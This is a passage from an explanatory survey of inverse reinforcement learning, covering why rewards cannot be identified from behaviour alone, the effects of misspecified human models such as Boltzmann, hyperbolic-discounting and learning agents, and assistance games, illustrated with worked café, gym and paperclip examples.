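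Even the person's inner workings may not reveal their reward function. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press another button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. This program is consistent with three accounts of what the agent wants. It may want the first button pressed, and the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want the second button pressed, and the switch releases it from a tiresome social obligation. Or the switch may change what it enjoys.

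### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists often choose the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, a rule called Occam's razor. One might hope that this rule would exclude planners as strange as these. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses usually needs a program about as long as the record itself.

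The argument uses six basic operations that any sensible programming language can express briefly. The first applies a planner to a reward function to get a policy. The second negates both the planner and the reward function. The third turns a policy into a reward function that rewards doing what the policy does, and the fourth turns a policy into a planner that always returns that policy. The fifth pairs a planner with a zero reward, and the sixth pairs a reward function with a greedy planner.

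Suppose the shortest program for a compatible pair is a million bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, and a few more operations turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If the whole conversion takes 200 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits. We can also start from the simplest compatible pair, so every degenerate pair is within 200 bits of the minimum, which is Proposition 7. Proposition 8 is that a reward function and its negative belong to pairs of about the same complexity, because two minus signs turn (p, R) into (−p, −R).

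Both propositions depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for their favourite pair and every other pair needs a very long description. Occam's razor would then select their favourite only because of how they designed the language. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the conversions never add more than some small number of bits, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled in general which languages are reasonable.

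They also consider counting running time as well as length. The greedy pair seems slow, because its planner has to check every action against what the person would have done. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, because its planner ignores the reward function. But the greedy pair can run about as fast too if its planner may read the program that computes the reward function and recognise the policy inside it. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost trivial. In an introductory note to Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He treats the argument as suggestive, but not as proof, for the ways machine learning penalises complicated models.

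### What the propositions leave open

"Within 200 bits" sounds close, but the usual way of turning complexity into probability halves the probability with every extra bit, and 200 halvings make a factor of about 10⁶⁰. The propositions thus allow that the pair most of us would accept is itself the shortest, by a wide enough margin for Occam's razor to pick it. Even the minus signs might cost ten bits, or a factor of a thousand. (That advantage would come from how the language happens to write "highest" and "lowest", though, and not from anything the person did.)

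To close this gap, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum (Conjecture 9). They argue for this without proving it, and note that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem.

Part of the case for the conjecture is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full description of the planner would have to include how strong this effect is for each person, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already contains much of this detail, since it records what the person would pay in every situation. The conjecture holds only if separating wants from errors takes *further* information that the policy lacks.

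The evidence is that people interpret the same behaviour differently. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations for the same actions. People also disagree about the rational answer to well-known gambling puzzles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The policy could include what the person would say when asked which of their actions were mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these answers shift with details as trivial as the order of the questions, so somebody still has to decide which answers count. They also cite the long history of failed attempts to derive what people want from what they do, as indicative rather than conclusive evidence.

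The conjecture seems likely to be true of real people, because they rely heavily on upbringing and context to explain one another's behaviour. But it would be false for a particular person if a short list of goals and biases were the most compact description of their behaviour.

### Wants and beliefs

Suppose a person walks to the café on a day when it is closed, tries the door and walks home. They may like the walk, but more probably they wanted to sit in the café and did not know it was closed. Classical IRL rules out the second explanation because it assumes that the person knows the environment's rules as well as the learner does.

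People with different beliefs and rewards can behave identically. Suppose walking to the café has a reward of −1, sitting in it has a reward of v, and the person believes it is open with probability q. Going then has an expected reward of qv − 1, and staying at home has a reward of 0. If v is 2 and q is 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational person at temperature 1 sets out on 69% of mornings. A more pessimistic person with v = 20 and q = 0.09 sets out equally often, because the choice depends only on the product qv, which is 1.8 for both. A machine that told them the café was open would help the first person a little and the second a great deal.

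Evans and colleagues built a model that infers wants, beliefs and biases together. Its simulated people move around a small grid of restaurants, choose noisily, and may hold false beliefs. They may also discount a reward that is d steps away by the factor 1/(1 + kd), where k is a constant. Someone who discounts this way might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A *naive* person does not foresee such reversals, so they set out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, pass a donut shop and give in. A *sophisticated* person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

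That longer route also leads past a noodle shop. If the shop is closed and the watcher doesn't know whether the person was aware of it, the person may also have taken the detour because they wanted noodles. The model links the person's belief about the shop to their preference for noodles. If they were confident that the shop was open, the detour is best explained by a strong liking for noodles. If they knew it was closed, the detour gives no evidence either way about whether they like noodles. When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route, false beliefs and plain preferences came up more often than avoiding temptation, and the model also ranked them higher.

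In another test, somebody chose the donut shop twice and the vegetarian café once, taking the long route to the café. The model gave a probability of 59% that they preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 human judges agreed. With a margin of seven points either way, 54% is no clear majority, but it is far from what counting visits would suggest. The agreement shows that the model's inferences roughly match people's, but not that either are correct, and Evans and colleagues name a better standard of comparison as a priority for further work. The model's conclusions also depend on a list of possible biases and a set of prior probabilities, both of which the researchers wrote down before they saw any behaviour.

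A watcher who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its choices without knowing its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments to maximise a health outcome that the watcher can measure. The system knows exactly what each treatment does for ordinary patients, but must now treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The paper gives two models of the world that agree on all the ordinary data but differ on these new patients. In one, their average outcome is 0.2 with the first treatment and 0.8 with the second. In the other, it is 0.8 with the first and 0.4 with the second. The watcher cannot tell which model the system has learned, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

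The data still narrow the advantage the agent could expect from the second treatment, from anywhere between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact test for when such limits rule out a decision, and show that observations from several environments can tighten them. If the agent learns that something about the patients has changed, but not what, the watcher cannot rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues study AI systems, but their mathematics applies to any agent that maximises expected value in its own model of the world. If the watcher cannot see the agent's real objective and does not know how it relates to the measured outcome, the limits return to −1 and 1.

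People also revise their beliefs with experience. Somebody new in town may try three cafés before settling on one, and the early visits are weaker evidence of their taste than the later ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer such a learner's reward function. They assume either that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero or that its policy converges on the Boltzmann-rational one. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Under either assumption, the person's mistakes fade with experience, which may not be true of the smoker.

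A bias that the watcher knows about can make a person's choices more informative about their reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't reveal the larger one. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the watcher learns which one it is.

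### Assumptions about what people are like

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation of behaviour could supply. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Since Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share such assumptions. This agreement makes the assumptions a natural starting point, though a widely shared prejudice would also produce agreement.

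They illustrate one candidate with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds an unlikely pair of tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he holds the tens. Her reward function in the second case is the negative of the one in the first, but her beliefs also differ, so she calls in both.

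If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high. We would then conclude that she wants the money. This assumes that the quantity we labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and we would have to justify that label. In practice, we would do so by watching Alice play when she knew what Bob held. But we would still be assuming that she does not reliably do the opposite of what she wants.

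Another proposal is to derive the planner from theory. Many biases might have been the best use of a limited brain in the conditions where humans evolved, so an observer who knew those conditions could work out which biases to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people roughly aim to maximise their evolutionary fitness, which people who use contraception would dispute.

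### Learning the planner from data

Paul Christiano argued in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that researchers who want to assume as little as possible cannot rely on a large dataset to reveal how people err. The essay examines the plan of observing what a user says and does, inferring the user's preferences and then acting on them. In the "easy" version of the problem, the machine has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. It could therefore predict the person perfectly, which is enough to copy them. To do *better* than the person, it also needs a model of which actions were mistakes, and accurate prediction does not provide one.

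Shah and colleagues tested how far a learned planner can get. They trained a neural network to stand in for the planner and simulated twelve kinds of people on grids of 14 by 14 squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some misjudged risks, and half of them also chose noisily. All the methods assumed that a person plans in the same way on every grid. This assumption still lets in the anti-rational pair, so the researchers added one of two others. In one method, they told the algorithm the rewards on 7,000 grids and asked it to infer the rewards on another 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained the planner to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then let it adjust planner and rewards together. For comparison, they also ran the joint adjustment without that head start. These are the results for a simulated person who was in fact perfectly rational:

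| What the algorithm had besides behaviour | Share of the maximum reward obtained with the inferred rewards | Accuracy in predicting actions on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| known rewards on other grids | 87% | 62% |
| a planner that starts out near rational | 89% | 64% |
| neither | 3% | 72% |

The algorithm with neither form of help was the best at predicting the person but recovered almost none of what they wanted. This is expected from Theorem 1, and it means that an observer cannot use predictive accuracy to check whether the inferred rewards are right.

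Averaged over all twelve kinds of people, the known rewards gave 90% of the maximum and the head start gave 86%. Using the same network but assuming perfect rationality gave 67%, and assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 80%. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because replacing the network with an exact planner raised the result for the rational person to 98%, a larger gain than learning the bias usually gave. The same exact planner got only 9% when the person was Boltzmann-rational. They recommend something between learning everything and fixing the biases in advance. Their experiments also allowed rewards only for places, not for actions, so the inferred reward could not simply be a reward for each action the person took.

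### Learning from people whose rewards are known

A watcher who has examples of behaviour together with the rewards behind it may not need the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that with enough examples and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred rewards converge on the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. Planning with that average gives the best expected result, as it does with Lazzati and Metelli's centroid.

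The behaviour can be arbitrarily strange, as long as it is strange in the same way in training and in use. In a simulated robotics task, some demonstrators reached for the mirror image of the goal, and the method still found near-optimal policies. In another, the demonstrators gestured towards the spot where an object should go without picking the object up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for the true rewards, while methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the new method matched or beat the learned planner for every kind of simulated person. The method failed mainly where the examples left parts of the environment without reward labels, and the trained policy then sometimes exploited errors in the inferred rewards.

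The labels replace the normative assumptions used elsewhere, because the network learns from them whether reaching left means wanting left or wanting right. But they don't help it distinguish people who behave alike and want different things. For example, among the people in the training data who go to the café and stay there, three in four might love the café while the rest hate the house. The method will then give every new person who behaves this way a reward of 0.75 for each step of sitting in the café and −0.25 for each step that begins at home, which matches neither group's reward function.

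In these experiments the labels came from simulators, where the programmer sets the reward. With real people, a researcher could assign goals, pay participants for reaching them, and record how they behave. The labels would be right only if the participants cared about the payment and little else. The method would work for their private lives only if people pursue their own goals with the same habits and blind spots they bring to a paid task.

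## What happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong?

In practice, a watcher usually relies on one behavioural model. No simple model matches a real person exactly, and this mismatch, or misspecification, causes a different problem from ambiguity. When a watcher can't tell whether a person loves the café or hates the house, the true reward function is still among the candidates. If the model is wrong, the candidates may not include the true reward function.

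Suppose a person gets a reward of −1 for walking to the café, 1 for each time step they sit there, and 0 for staying at home or leaving the café. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the café and staying there is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. But this person considers only the immediate reward, and chooses with Boltzmann noise at temperature 1. At home, they compare −1 with 0 and set out 27% of the time. In the café, they compare 1 with 0 and stay 73% of the time.

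A watcher who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model believes that these choices take the whole future into account. Every reward function that fits the behaviour under that model makes staying at home the best policy there, so a machine that used any of them would keep the person out of the café. More film would only measure the 27% more precisely and make the watcher surer of the wrong answer. (A watcher who mistakes deliberate teaching for ordinary behaviour makes the same kind of error.)

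### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate define when a wrong model still gives a right answer. Let f be the watcher's model, g the way the person really behaves, and R the person's reward function. The watcher sees the policy g(R) and finds some reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The model f is *robust* to misspecification with g if every such R′ is equivalent to R. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f can produce any behaviour that g can, that the watcher would always find a reward function equivalent to R if f were correct, and that f and g differ.

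Suppose we assume that a person follows model f, but they actually follow g. As long as f gives acceptable answers when it is correct, it is robust to g if and only if a person who follows g always acts like someone who follows f with an equivalent reward function. A wrong temperature meets this condition because it only rescales the rewards.

Theorem 56 shows that a watcher who uses the Boltzmann-rational model correctly identifies the optimal policies if the person has a nonzero probability of taking every action and the most likely actions in each state are the optimal ones. The probabilities can otherwise follow any pattern. The short-sighted person fails the second condition because their most likely action at home is to stay there.

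Getting the whole ranking of policies right is much harder. Suppose the house-hater, who loses 0.9 by any needless step at home or needless trip from the café, finds it hard to leave home. They set out from home 60% of the time and stay in the café 90% of the time. A watcher who assumes temperature 1 infers losses of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 at home and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in the café. Under these inferred rewards, going to the café and staying there is still the best policy. But a person who starts at home loses about 4.1 by never moving and 10.4 by always moving. Never moving therefore looks better than always moving, although it is actually worse.

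Theorem 57 shows that the only error that always preserves the ranking is a wrong temperature. The temperature may depend on the person's reward function, but it must be the same in every state. The house-hater in this example, however, effectively has a temperature of 2.2 at home and 0.41 in the café. For maximum causal entropy, Theorem 59 shows that the only error that always preserves the ranking is a wrong weight on entropy.

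Assuming the wrong one of the two noisy models can produce a wrong estimate of the person's rewards. In the earlier example, a person who follows maximum causal entropy chooses the street with three cafés over the square 69% of the time. A watcher who assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that the best café on the street is worth about 0.9 more than the one on the square, when it is worth 0.2 less.

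The perfectly rational model tolerates no error (Theorem 58). Each pattern of optimal actions corresponds to exactly one set of optimal policies, so the watcher infers the wrong set if the person shows any other pattern. For example, a noisy café-lover takes each available action some of the time in both places. A watcher who treats every action that occurs as optimal would conclude that this person is indifferent to everything. A practical algorithm might ignore the rarer actions, but that means using a different model of the person, in which the most common action is optimal.

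### Nearly right models

A slightly wrong behavioural model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate measure this error with the same distance as before, from 0 for reward functions that rank policies identically to 1 for those that rank them in the opposite order. Their Theorem 71 shows that small errors in the predicted policy are guaranteed to cause only small errors in the reward if and only if distant reward functions always produce clearly different policies. Theorem 72 shows that no continuous behavioural model, including either noisy model, has this property.

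The difficulty comes from people who hardly care which outcome they get. Suppose sitting in the café is worth 0.001 to one person and −0.001 to another, and everything else is worth 0 to both. They rank all policies in opposite orders, but at temperature 1 both choose almost at random, and their choice frequencies differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An error of that size in the model could lead the watcher to mistake one for the other. The ordinary café-lover sets out 71% of the time, so that frequency would have to be wrong by 21 percentage points before the watcher misjudged the best action at home. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof concerns only reward functions very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice and could be excluded by setting a minimum size.

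A second set of theorems concerns errors in the discount factor or in the environment's rules. If the watcher is slightly wrong about either, a reward function inferred with any of the three standard models is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies (Theorems 62 and 63), or even to be less than 0.5 away from the true reward function (Theorems 73 and 74). For the discount factor, this requires only that actions have some effect on what happens next. Skalse and Abate find the result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell which one a person used.

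This happens because potential shaping leaves the rewards ambiguous. If the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the watcher assumes 0.91, then any discount factor we use to judge the result must differ from at least one of the two. Shaping can then do harm, as it did with the less patient machine. Suppose the watcher sees the noisy café-lover and correctly sets the rewards for staying at home and leaving the café to zero. Assuming 0.91, the watcher then infers rewards of 0.99 for sitting in the café and −0.01 for walking there, close to the true values of 1 and 0. But without knowing that the other two rewards are zero, the watcher could also choose 18.99 for sitting, −182.01 for walking there, 200 for leaving and 0 for staying at home. These rewards fit the behaviour equally well at 0.91, but at the true discount factor of 0.9 they make it best to leave the café and stay at home.

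The theorems show that a small error in the discount factor can ruin the inference, though not that every such error will. To keep the damage small, a watcher needs other information about the rewards. The watcher can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that this mistake can be catastrophic.

### Preferences that reverse with time

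People may not discount future rewards by a constant factor. Many behavioural studies favour *hyperbolic* discounting, the rule Evans and colleagues used, in which a reward t steps away has the weight 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. The person can go home instead of buying or exercising, for a reward of 0.

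With k = 1, the weights for the present step and the next two are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining and exercising is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The person's preference has reversed although their rewards haven't changed. Only discounting by a constant factor rules out such reversals.

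A person can act on such preferences in several ways. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership, expecting to use it, but then goes home instead. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and doesn't buy it. With a constant discount factor, all three would follow an ordinary optimal policy. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each type and leave open which one best describes people.

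Even a watcher who knows exactly how the person discounts may not learn enough to find the policy that is optimal with a constant discount factor. Compare two naive people, both with k = 1 and temperature 1:

| Reward for | Wants to be fit | Likes owning a membership |
|---|---|---|
| buying | −1 | 1 |
| exercising | −16 | −1 |
| enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| going home | 0 | 0 |

To both people, buying the membership appears to be worth 1 more than going home, but once they have it, exercising appears to be worth 1 less than going home. Both therefore buy 73% of the time and then exercise 27% of the time. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 to the first person, so they should exercise. The second should buy the membership and go home. A machine designed to help people follow through on their long-term plans could not be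 used to determine from their behaviour which of the two to encourage to exercise.

Theorem 9 shows that this problem arises for all three noisy types, in almost any environment where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. If the machine's constant discount factor differs from the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present one, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies for the machine. With k = 1, a discount factor of 0.5 matches the person's weight one step ahead but not two steps ahead, where the weight is 1/3 for the person and 1/4 for the machine. Theorem 8 shows that a mismatch further ahead also causes the problem in some environments.

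A watcher who wrongly assumed a constant discount factor of 0.9 would do worse. This watcher would see the first person exercise only 27% of the time and infer that exercising and its benefits are together worth 1 less than going home. At that discount factor, they are actually worth 11 more (−16 + 27). Skalse and Abate leave a general analysis of wrongly assumed discount functions to later work.

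### How much error is too much?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a model of a person has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They found that small errors in the model can cause catastrophic errors in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, so halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward's error. They checked their theory on discrete and continuous control tasks, with simulated and human data.

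One of these conditions is that a single reward function fits the data best. Many of the results also need *strong log-concavity*, which means roughly that the fit worsens quickly enough as the reward function moves away from the best one. If the watcher's figure for how often the café-lover sets out from home is off by one percentage point, the inferred gap between the two actions changes by only about 0.05. But for someone who makes the better choice 99.9% of the time, lowering that figure by one percentage point reduces the inferred gap from 6.9 to 4.5. Quite different large gaps fit the data almost equally well, so a small error in the model can change the inferred gap a lot.

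Skalse and Abate object that a unique best-fitting reward function is rare in practice, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring the error as the straight-line distance between reward functions. Doubling all the rewards can produce a large distance without changing any decision. The two people who hardly care about the café are very close by this measure, but they want opposite things. The linear limit is still useful if a researcher has already fixed the scale and removed the ambiguity by other means, but those steps require further assumptions.

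*Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan, compares using the right model of a biased person with using a default Boltzmann model. With the right model, a bias can be informative, as it was for the over-optimistic person near the hole. But in randomly generated environments, a watcher who used the default did far worse than one who used the right model. The same happened in a simulated driving task, whose examples included a short-sighted driver.

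They then gave the watcher the right type of bias but the wrong strength. They scored the results by log loss, which is high when the watcher assigns a low probability to the truth. In many cases, a watcher that knew only the type of bias did much better than one using the Boltzmann default. In the driving task, assuming even the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

The short-sighted café-goer from the start of this section shows how this can happen. Suppose the watcher knows that staying at home and leaving the café are worth 0, and works out the other two rewards under three different models:

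| Assumed model | Reward for walking to the café | Reward for sitting there | Best plan from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| considers only the present step (correct) | −1 | 1 | go to the café |
| considers the present step and the next | −1.47 | 0.53 | go to the café |
| Boltzmann-rational, considers the whole future | −1.9 | 0.1 | stay at home |

The last column gives the plan of a machine that uses the inferred rewards and considers the whole future with a discount factor of 0.9. The second model is wrong about how far ahead the person looks, and its rewards are wrong too, but they still lead to the right plan. In the third model, a dislike of the walk and a lack of interest in the café account for all of the person's short-sightedness. This example doesn't show how accurate a model has to be in general, and with a longer walk the second model might also have led to the wrong plan.

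### People who are still learning

A fixed model of behaviour is also wrong at first for someone who is still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two assumptions about such a person. The weaker one is that the person's average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

Under this assumption, the observer can learn which action is best. In a simple repeated choice, such as ordering a drink every day, the observer can predict that the person's favourite is whatever they ordered last time. With rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who acted on these predictions would lose at most 1 more in total than the person does (Proposition 3). If the person has lost no more than 100 after 10,000 days, the observer has lost no more than 101, or about 0.01 per day. When there are many states, the observer can use a similar rule based on the person's last action in each state, and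 the extra loss is at most the number of states.

The observer can't learn the full reward function in this way. In the proof, a person orders the first drink every day. They may like only that drink or like all the drinks equally, and in both cases their regret is zero from the start. Whatever the observer predicts will be wrong by a fixed amount every day in at least one of these cases. For the same reason, the observer can't predict how often a noisy person with that reward function would order each drink (Propositions 1 and 2). Assuming vanishing regret therefore leaves much the same ambiguity as assuming perfect rationality. A person may try several drinks before settling on one, but the assumption does not guarantee this.

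The stronger assumption is that the person chooses with Boltzmann noise, using their own estimates of each action's value, and that these estimates converge on the true values. The observer can then count how often the person has taken each action and convert the frequencies into value gaps. Early choices reflect poor estimates, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the total error of this method for a single repeated choice (Proposition 5) and for many states (Proposition 6). If the person learns at a typical rate, the average error shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T steps. These bounds apply only once the person has tried every action, and they weaken if some actions are very rare.

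With many states, this method recovers only the differences in value between actions in each state, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains even after the person has finished learning.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture that some algorithm can predict a Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities with an average error that shrinks to zero. They measure this error by a standard divergence between probability distributions. They have not proved this for a single repeated choice or for many states. They have proved that if such an algorithm exists for a single repeated choice, it would also identify the best action.

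### Limiting the loss instead of modelling the mistakes

A watcher can specify how much reward people lose through their mistakes without specifying how they make them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume the watcher knows an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour if, under it, the behaviour falls short by no more than that limit. When several people share a reward function, the watcher keeps only the reward functions compatible with everyone's behaviour.

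This approach can handle the short-sighted café-goer without any model of short-sightedness. Suppose, for simplicity, that their choices have no noise, so they start at home and stay there for ever. Under their true rewards, this loses 8. If the watcher sets the limit at 10, the true reward function stays in the set, along with many others, including some under which home is the best place to be. A limit of 2 excludes the true reward function, and the watcher is again confident and wrong.

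Adding another person cannot enlarge the set of possible reward functions if the existing limits stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new person spends enough time, relative to the loss the watcher allows them, on actions that nobody else has taken. They also give two conditions under which the set comes close to the one an optimal demonstrator would leave. The first is that some weighted mixture of the observed behaviour is close to optimal and the corresponding weighted average of the limits is small. The second is that, for every badly wrong reward function, at least one person's limit rules it out. This doesn't require anyone to be close to optimal, but it does require some of the limits to be nearly exact as well as valid.

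The researchers tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that carry a traveller to another square. In one test, each simulated demonstrator knew only one portal and ignored the others, so every demonstrator was poor but together they covered all 20. The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards, where zero is ideal. With 1 demonstrator the average shortfall was 0.389, and with 20 it was 0.043. A maximum-entropy method's shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the demonstrators' common detours as evidence of what they wanted. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, the new method's shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002, and the maximum-entropy method's from 0.594 to 0.330.

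In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to rate answers to arithmetic tasks that require up to five calls to software tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others. The trained model rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, less than the 50% that a constant reward would get.

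The set still contains uninformative reward functions, such as one that values everything equally, so Kim and colleagues need another rule to choose from the set. They select the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy that the watcher knows or assumes to be much worse. In the language-model experiment, the original model can serve as this baseline. In both experiments, the researchers simulated the demonstrators and designed their mistakes.

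With real people, the limits may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how robust the results are. But the watcher can't tell from behaviour alone when to stop tightening, because someone who stays at home every day looks the same whether they are losing 8 or nothing.

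## How much is lost because the person ignores the learner?

Someone who stays at home every day could clear up a watcher's doubts by behaving differently for a while. In nearly all the results so far, the person has no reason to do this, because what the watcher learns doesn't affect the person's reward. An *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), gives them a reason. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, which is the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward function, and the machine starts with a probability for each possible one. Both players see the state and each other's actions throughout the game.

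The machine can get more reward if it learns what the person's reward function is. Because that reward is also the person's, both benefit when the person teaches the machine, and neither has to be told to take part.

Classical IRL is one player's half of this game. Suppose the person demonstrates first and the machine then acts alone. A player's *best reply* is the policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other player. If the person acts in isolation, the machine's best reply is to estimate how probable each reward function is, assuming the person was simply doing the task, and then to maximise the average reward function (Theorem 2). This is IRL followed by the kind of averaging that Lazzati and Metelli use, so a machine that can only watch an isolated demonstrator cannot improve on IRL.

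However, the person may be able to do better than by ignoring the learner. In some games, the person's best reply to a machine that runs IRL is to depart from the behaviour that IRL assumes (Theorem 3).

### Paperclips and staples

In the example behind the theorem, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person acts once and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The machine then acts once and can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. At the start, the machine treats all values of θ as equally likely.

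An isolated person makes two of whichever item they prefer, and has a reason to make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A machine that observes two staples therefore infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and a mixed batch of 50 each is worth 50, so the machine makes 90 staples. If it observes one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5. The mixed batch is still worth 50, but 90 of either item are worth 45, so it makes the mixed batch.

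A person who knows how the machine will respond can add up both contributions:

| The person makes | The machine makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

One of each beats two staples when 51 is more than 92(1 − θ), or when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report these thresholds. If the machine comes to expect this behaviour, its responses stay the same, so neither player has a reason to change.

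A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If they ignore the machine, they make two staples worth 1.02 and the machine adds 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the machine's contribution rises to 50 and the total to 51. Making one of each is a *pedagogic demonstration*, which is behaviour that the person chooses partly for what it will teach the machine.

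From the paper's numbers, we can calculate that the expected total is 69.00 if the person acts in isolation, about 69.27 if they teach, and about 69.28 if the machine knows θ from the start. Teaching recovers about 98% of what is lost because the machine doesn't know θ, but that loss is only 0.4% of the total. It is small because only about 11% of possible preferences lie between the two thresholds, and people with other preferences would do the same thing with or without a machine. The loss depends heavily on the machine's options. If the machine could make 60 of each instead of 50, teaching would add about 2.4 on average instead of 0.27.

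Watching the isolated person for longer would not reduce this loss, because they would make the same choice every day. That choice shows only whether they prefer staples, and since the two possibilities are equally likely, it carries one bit of information. A person who is teaching chooses among three messages, with probabilities of about 45%, 11% and 45%, so their choice carries about 1.39 bits.

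That comparison assumes the person is perfectly rational. A Boltzmann-rational person at temperature 1 with θ = 0.49 would make two staples 34.0% of the time, one of each 33.3% of the time and two paperclips 32.7% of the time. With unlimited data, the machine could work out θ exactly from these frequencies, even though the person isn't trying to teach. But the mixed batch is the machine's best option only if θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and the machine would need to watch about 700 choices to tell 0.49 from 4/9 with 95% confidence. A person who was teaching could use one choice to show that the mixed batch is best, so this noisy person slows the machine's learning by ignoring it.

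### Do people teach, and does it help?

In larger problems, the exact best reply takes too much computation to find. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it with a rule that balances the reward a path earns against how closely its mixture of features matches what the machine would predict, on average, from someone with that reward function.

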